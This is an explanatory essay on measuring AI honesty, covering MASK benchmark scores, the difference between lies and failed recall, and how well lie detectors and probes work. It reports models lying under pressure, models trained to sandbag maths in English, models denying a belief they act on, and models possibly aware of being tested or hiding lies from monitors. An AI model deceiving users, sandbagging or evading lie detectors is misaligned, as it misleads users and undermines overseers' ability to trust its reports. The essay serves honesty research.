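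Ren and colleagues excluded requests that nobody would take seriously and prompts that offered new evidence, because such evidence might reasonably change a model's beliefs. They chose scenarios in which a false reply could plausibly deceive someone, but they did not test separately whether the model intended to deceive.

The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of examples.

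| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

The smallest model lied least, but mostly because it evaded or had no stable belief to contradict. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The correlation with honesty weakened when the researchers excluded propositions on which a model had no belief. So larger models seem less honest partly because they know more things they could lie about.

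A stricter version runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if it lies even once. With this rule, GPT-4o's rate of lying rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. This version is sensitive to occasional slips. A model with an independent 10% chance of contradicting itself on each attempt would count as lying on about 65% of examples (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

### Recent scores

Scores have risen a lot since the first tests. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3% for honesty without thinking and 82.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking scores 95.3%, and the highest score on the leaderboard is 96.3%.

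A model's honesty score is higher than the share of examples in which it told the truth, because the score also counts as honest the examples where the model evaded or had no belief. Scale Labs reports that these make up roughly 25 to 35% of examples. If they made up 30% for a model that scored 96%, the model would have stated its belief under pressure in only 66% of examples. A model can also raise its score by becoming less consistent, since it can't lie about something on which it has no stable view.

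*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the honesty tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 95.4% on MASK, which only matches the best earlier Claude models. Yet it answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with about 41% for the previous best. Its knowledge improved, but its honesty as measured by MASK did not. Scores did rise on two of the card's broader tests, from 76% to 80% on whether a model corrects a user's false premise and from 80.8% to 93.8% on whether it invents material missing from its prompt.

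Models may also score highly partly because they recognise that they are being tested. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as John Doe for this reason. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI asks readers to weigh the results alongside the model's awareness of being evaluated and the limits of monitoring.

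### How developers define honesty

Developers have not always separated honesty from truthfulness. According to Ren and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 model card described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models provide accurate and factual information. A model could do better on such tests simply by learning more facts.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model, discusses "high standards of honesty" as part of Claude's ethics. It also has a category of "performative assertions", which thezvi illustrates in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* with the examples of playing another character or devil's advocate. The category helps with the first premise of the argument, since an actor's lines don't express the actor's beliefs. The press release about Oasis is a harder case because the promoter knows that the model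 is only writing what he asked for, but the readers don't.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) deliberately ignore this distinction in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, even when it fits a character the model is playing. They acknowledge that such statements aren't clear cases of deception, but argue that users see the same false content either way. That is a good reason to detect these statements, though "falsehood the model could have avoided" would describe them better than "lie".

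### A control for unstable answers

MASK's repeated questions filter out some cases where the model's belief is unstable, but the questions are all neutral. They don't measure how often the model would get the fact wrong in a press release written without any pressure to lie.

Here is a hypothetical test that includes such a control. A model states 80 facts when asked neutrally. Under pressure, it contradicts 24 of them, or 30%. The argument in its simple form would count 24 lies. But the model also contradicts 10 of the same 80 facts under a neutral rewording, where it has nothing to gain:

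effect of pressure = 24 − 10 = 14 facts, or 17.5% of the 80

If the pressure prompt would have disrupted recall as much as the rewording did, only the excess of 14 is evidence that pressure made a difference. The calculation doesn't show which 14 facts those are or why the pressure mattered. The model might have tried to mislead someone, followed the instructions without regard to truth, or found the user's wrong answer more plausible.

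The reworded prompt has to be a fair control for the pressure prompt. If the pressure prompt is a 300-word request for a press release, the control should be an equally long request for an accurate press release. A short paraphrase would probably disrupt recall less, making the effect of pressure look larger than it is.

Ren and colleagues tried something close to removing the incentive when they added an instruction to be honest and truthful. The instruction raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8. It contained no facts, so failed recall doesn't easily explain the improvement. But the models may have evaded more often rather than stated the truth more often, and either would raise the honesty score.

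### Four causes of one false answer

A model that wrongly says Oasis first played at the Haçienda may never have encoded the right venue, or may have encoded it but failed to recall it. It may also have had the right answer available but withheld it, either to please the user or for some other purpose. The table shows what a tester should expect in each case.

| Cause | Incentive removed | Reworded with the incentive kept | Thinking allowed | Activations read |
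| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not encoded | Still wrong | Still wrong, perhaps with a different name | Rarely helps | No right answer |
| Not recalled | Still wrong | May be right | Often right | May contain the right answer |
| Overridden to please the user | Right | Still follows the user's view | May mention what the user wants | May contain the right answer |
| Deliberately withheld | Right | Still wrong | May state the fact and the reason for hiding it | May contain the right answer |

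Finding the right answer in the model's activations rules out little more than ignorance, because the answer can be there under any of the other three causes. Removing the incentive is more informative, as is giving the model the opening of an article about Oasis, which tests encoding directly.

The last two causes come apart if the tester changes what the user wants. Suppose the user now says that he thinks it was the Boardwalk. A model that was trying to please him will agree. A model that is hiding the answer because the operator of a quiz app told it to will go on hiding it. (Pleasing the user can still involve lying, if the model believes one thing and sincerely asserts another.)

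These tests can fail when the motive depends on the wording. Cooney and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen to do badly on maths questions in English but normally in every other language. Translating a question into French would produce the right answer, as it might for a model that handled English badly. A tester who relied on rewording would conclude that the models were hiding nothing. The models' thinking reveals the real cause, because they reasoned about underperforming on 94% of maths questions from outside their training data.

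### Lies that never contradict a neutral answer

An evaluator can misjudge a model's honesty by calling failed recall a lie. The opposite error, mistaking a lie for an honest error, is easier to miss because a model that tells the same lie under every condition never contradicts itself. MASK would record the lie as a false belief and classify the model as honest but inaccurate.

Cooney and colleagues built models that behave in this way. They trained some to assume that the user is a woman and to deny it when asked. In one example, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery. The model writes "je suis allée", using the feminine ending. When asked whether it thinks the user is male or female, the model replies that it has no information about the user's gender. In its thinking, it writes that it does know and that it should deny this in its answer.

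A neutral question therefore doesn't always reveal a model's belief, but a task that depends on the belief may. The researchers tested for such a belief using situations that were not in the models' training. The models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the supposed gender in 60% of cases on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

Earlier models that researchers had trained to lie often did worse on such checks. One that was supposed to believe the user was female still assumed the user was a man in 23% of cases. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything contrary to what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or it might produce the sentence as a conditioned response. In either case the model isn't lying, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the sentence is right,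 though the study would record a miss.

### How well lie detectors work

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors:

- A judge, another language model, reads the whole reply including the thinking.
- One probe reads activations from the reply itself.
- A second probe reads activations at the moment the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?".
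- A classifier uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors worked fairly well on 31 open models prompted to lie, and tended to work better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to lie, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the probe on the reply, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions. The judge scored 0.82, partly because they had kept only training examples in which the thinking revealed the hidden belief.

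Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about many of the replies it flags if lies are rare. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how an earlier study had set its probe's threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies, instead of at least 96%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a model gives 10,000 replies and 100 of them are lies. At those rates, the probe would catch 73 lies and also flag 99 honest replies, so more than half of the replies it flagged would be honest.

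A detector may also respond to something that usually accompanies lying. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight older probes on three models that played 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-Earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly as a default assistant and collected 8,916 replies.

The scores in the table are for Llama-3.3-70B. Each is the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance level and a lower score means the probe tends to rank the false answer higher. In the first column, the true answers come from the assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's instructions. In the second column, both answers follow the character's instructions. In the third, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one doesn't.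 For instance, if the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | True answer disobeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
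| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the older probes treated obedience as a sign of truth. This is a serious fault in a lie detector, because a model that lies on its operator's instructions is being obedient. The new probe's training examples included questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence, since it had not trained on them. But the probe detects whether a statement agrees with what the assistant would normally say, which leaves open whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

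### What visible reasoning reveals

Judging by the judge's results, reading a model's thinking looks like the best way to detect lies, at least when the thinking mentions the lie. Cooney and colleagues warn that their trained models may write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reach their answers, because the training text included that reasoning. In the prompted tests, the researchers also never told the models to hide a lie from someone reading their thinking, and more capable models may be better at hiding one.

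A model's thinking can reveal a motive that its answer leaves out. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model reasons in its thinking about how someone will grade or reward it. Such a passage just before a false answer is evidence that the model was responding to an incentive, though a model may also respond to one without mentioning it in its thinking.

The absence of a fact from a model's thinking is even weaker evidence about what the model knows. *Thinking to Recall* and Ma and Hewitt's training experiment both suggest that a model can retrieve a fact without writing down how. A tester who finds no mention of the Boardwalk in a model's thinking can't conclude that the model was unable to name it.

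### Getting models to admit lies

A simpler approach is to ask the model whether it lied. After GPT-4o replied under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it this in a prompt meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role. Among the replies that MASK had labeled as honest or lying, GPT-4o's answers matched the label 83.6% of the time.

They take this as support for the labels. The agreement suggests that, once the pressure was gone, GPT-4o could usually tell that its earlier statement was false. But a model that had failed to recall a fact, and then recalled it when asked again, might also say its first answer was false. An admission would be better evidence of lying if it included the model's reason for giving the false answer, and if removing that reason changed the answer.

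Training can also directly target a model's tendency to lie. Ren and colleagues trained two Llama-2 models to bring their activations closer to those they produced when instructed to be honest. Honesty scores rose by 6.6 percentage points for the smaller model and 13.1 for the larger, but many lies remained.

Cooney and colleagues suggest rewarding models for confessing when asked whether they lied. To decide which confessions to reward, developers would already need to know when the model had lied, which is what the confessions are meant to reveal. If developers treated contradictions as evidence of lying, they would also reward the model for confessing to lies when it had only failed to recall something. They could start with cases where the prompt contains the fact and the motive to lie is clear, then check whether the model also confesses when the fact is in its weights.

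### Saying "I don't know"

A model that says it doesn't know where Oasis first played might name the Boardwalk if the question were worded differently. Its answer is still honest if it can't produce the name in the present conversation, just as a person is honest when they say they can't remember a neighbor's name. "I can't recall" would be more accurate than "I don't know". If the model claimed that its training text never mentioned the gig, it would be claiming more than it could tell from failing to recall the name.

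A model can often recall a fact if it thinks first, but how hard it should try depends on what the answer is for. For a pub quiz, a quick "I don't know" does no harm. If a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the model should try harder, or at least warn that it answered without doing so. Often the developer or the user has limited how much the model can think, and so shares the responsibility.

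A model shouldn't simply guess more often, because when Tao and colleagues stopped models from replying "unsure", most of the models' answers were still wrong. Offering the Boardwalk as a possibility would give the user the information without overstating it.

A model can also lie by saying "I don't know." The model that claimed to have no information about the user's gender had already used that information when it chose feminine French endings. MASK doesn't measure lies of omission, and it would count a false "I don't know" under pressure as evasion, which raises the honesty score. To catch such a reply, a tester has to give the model tasks that depend on the fact it claims not to know and see whether it uses it.
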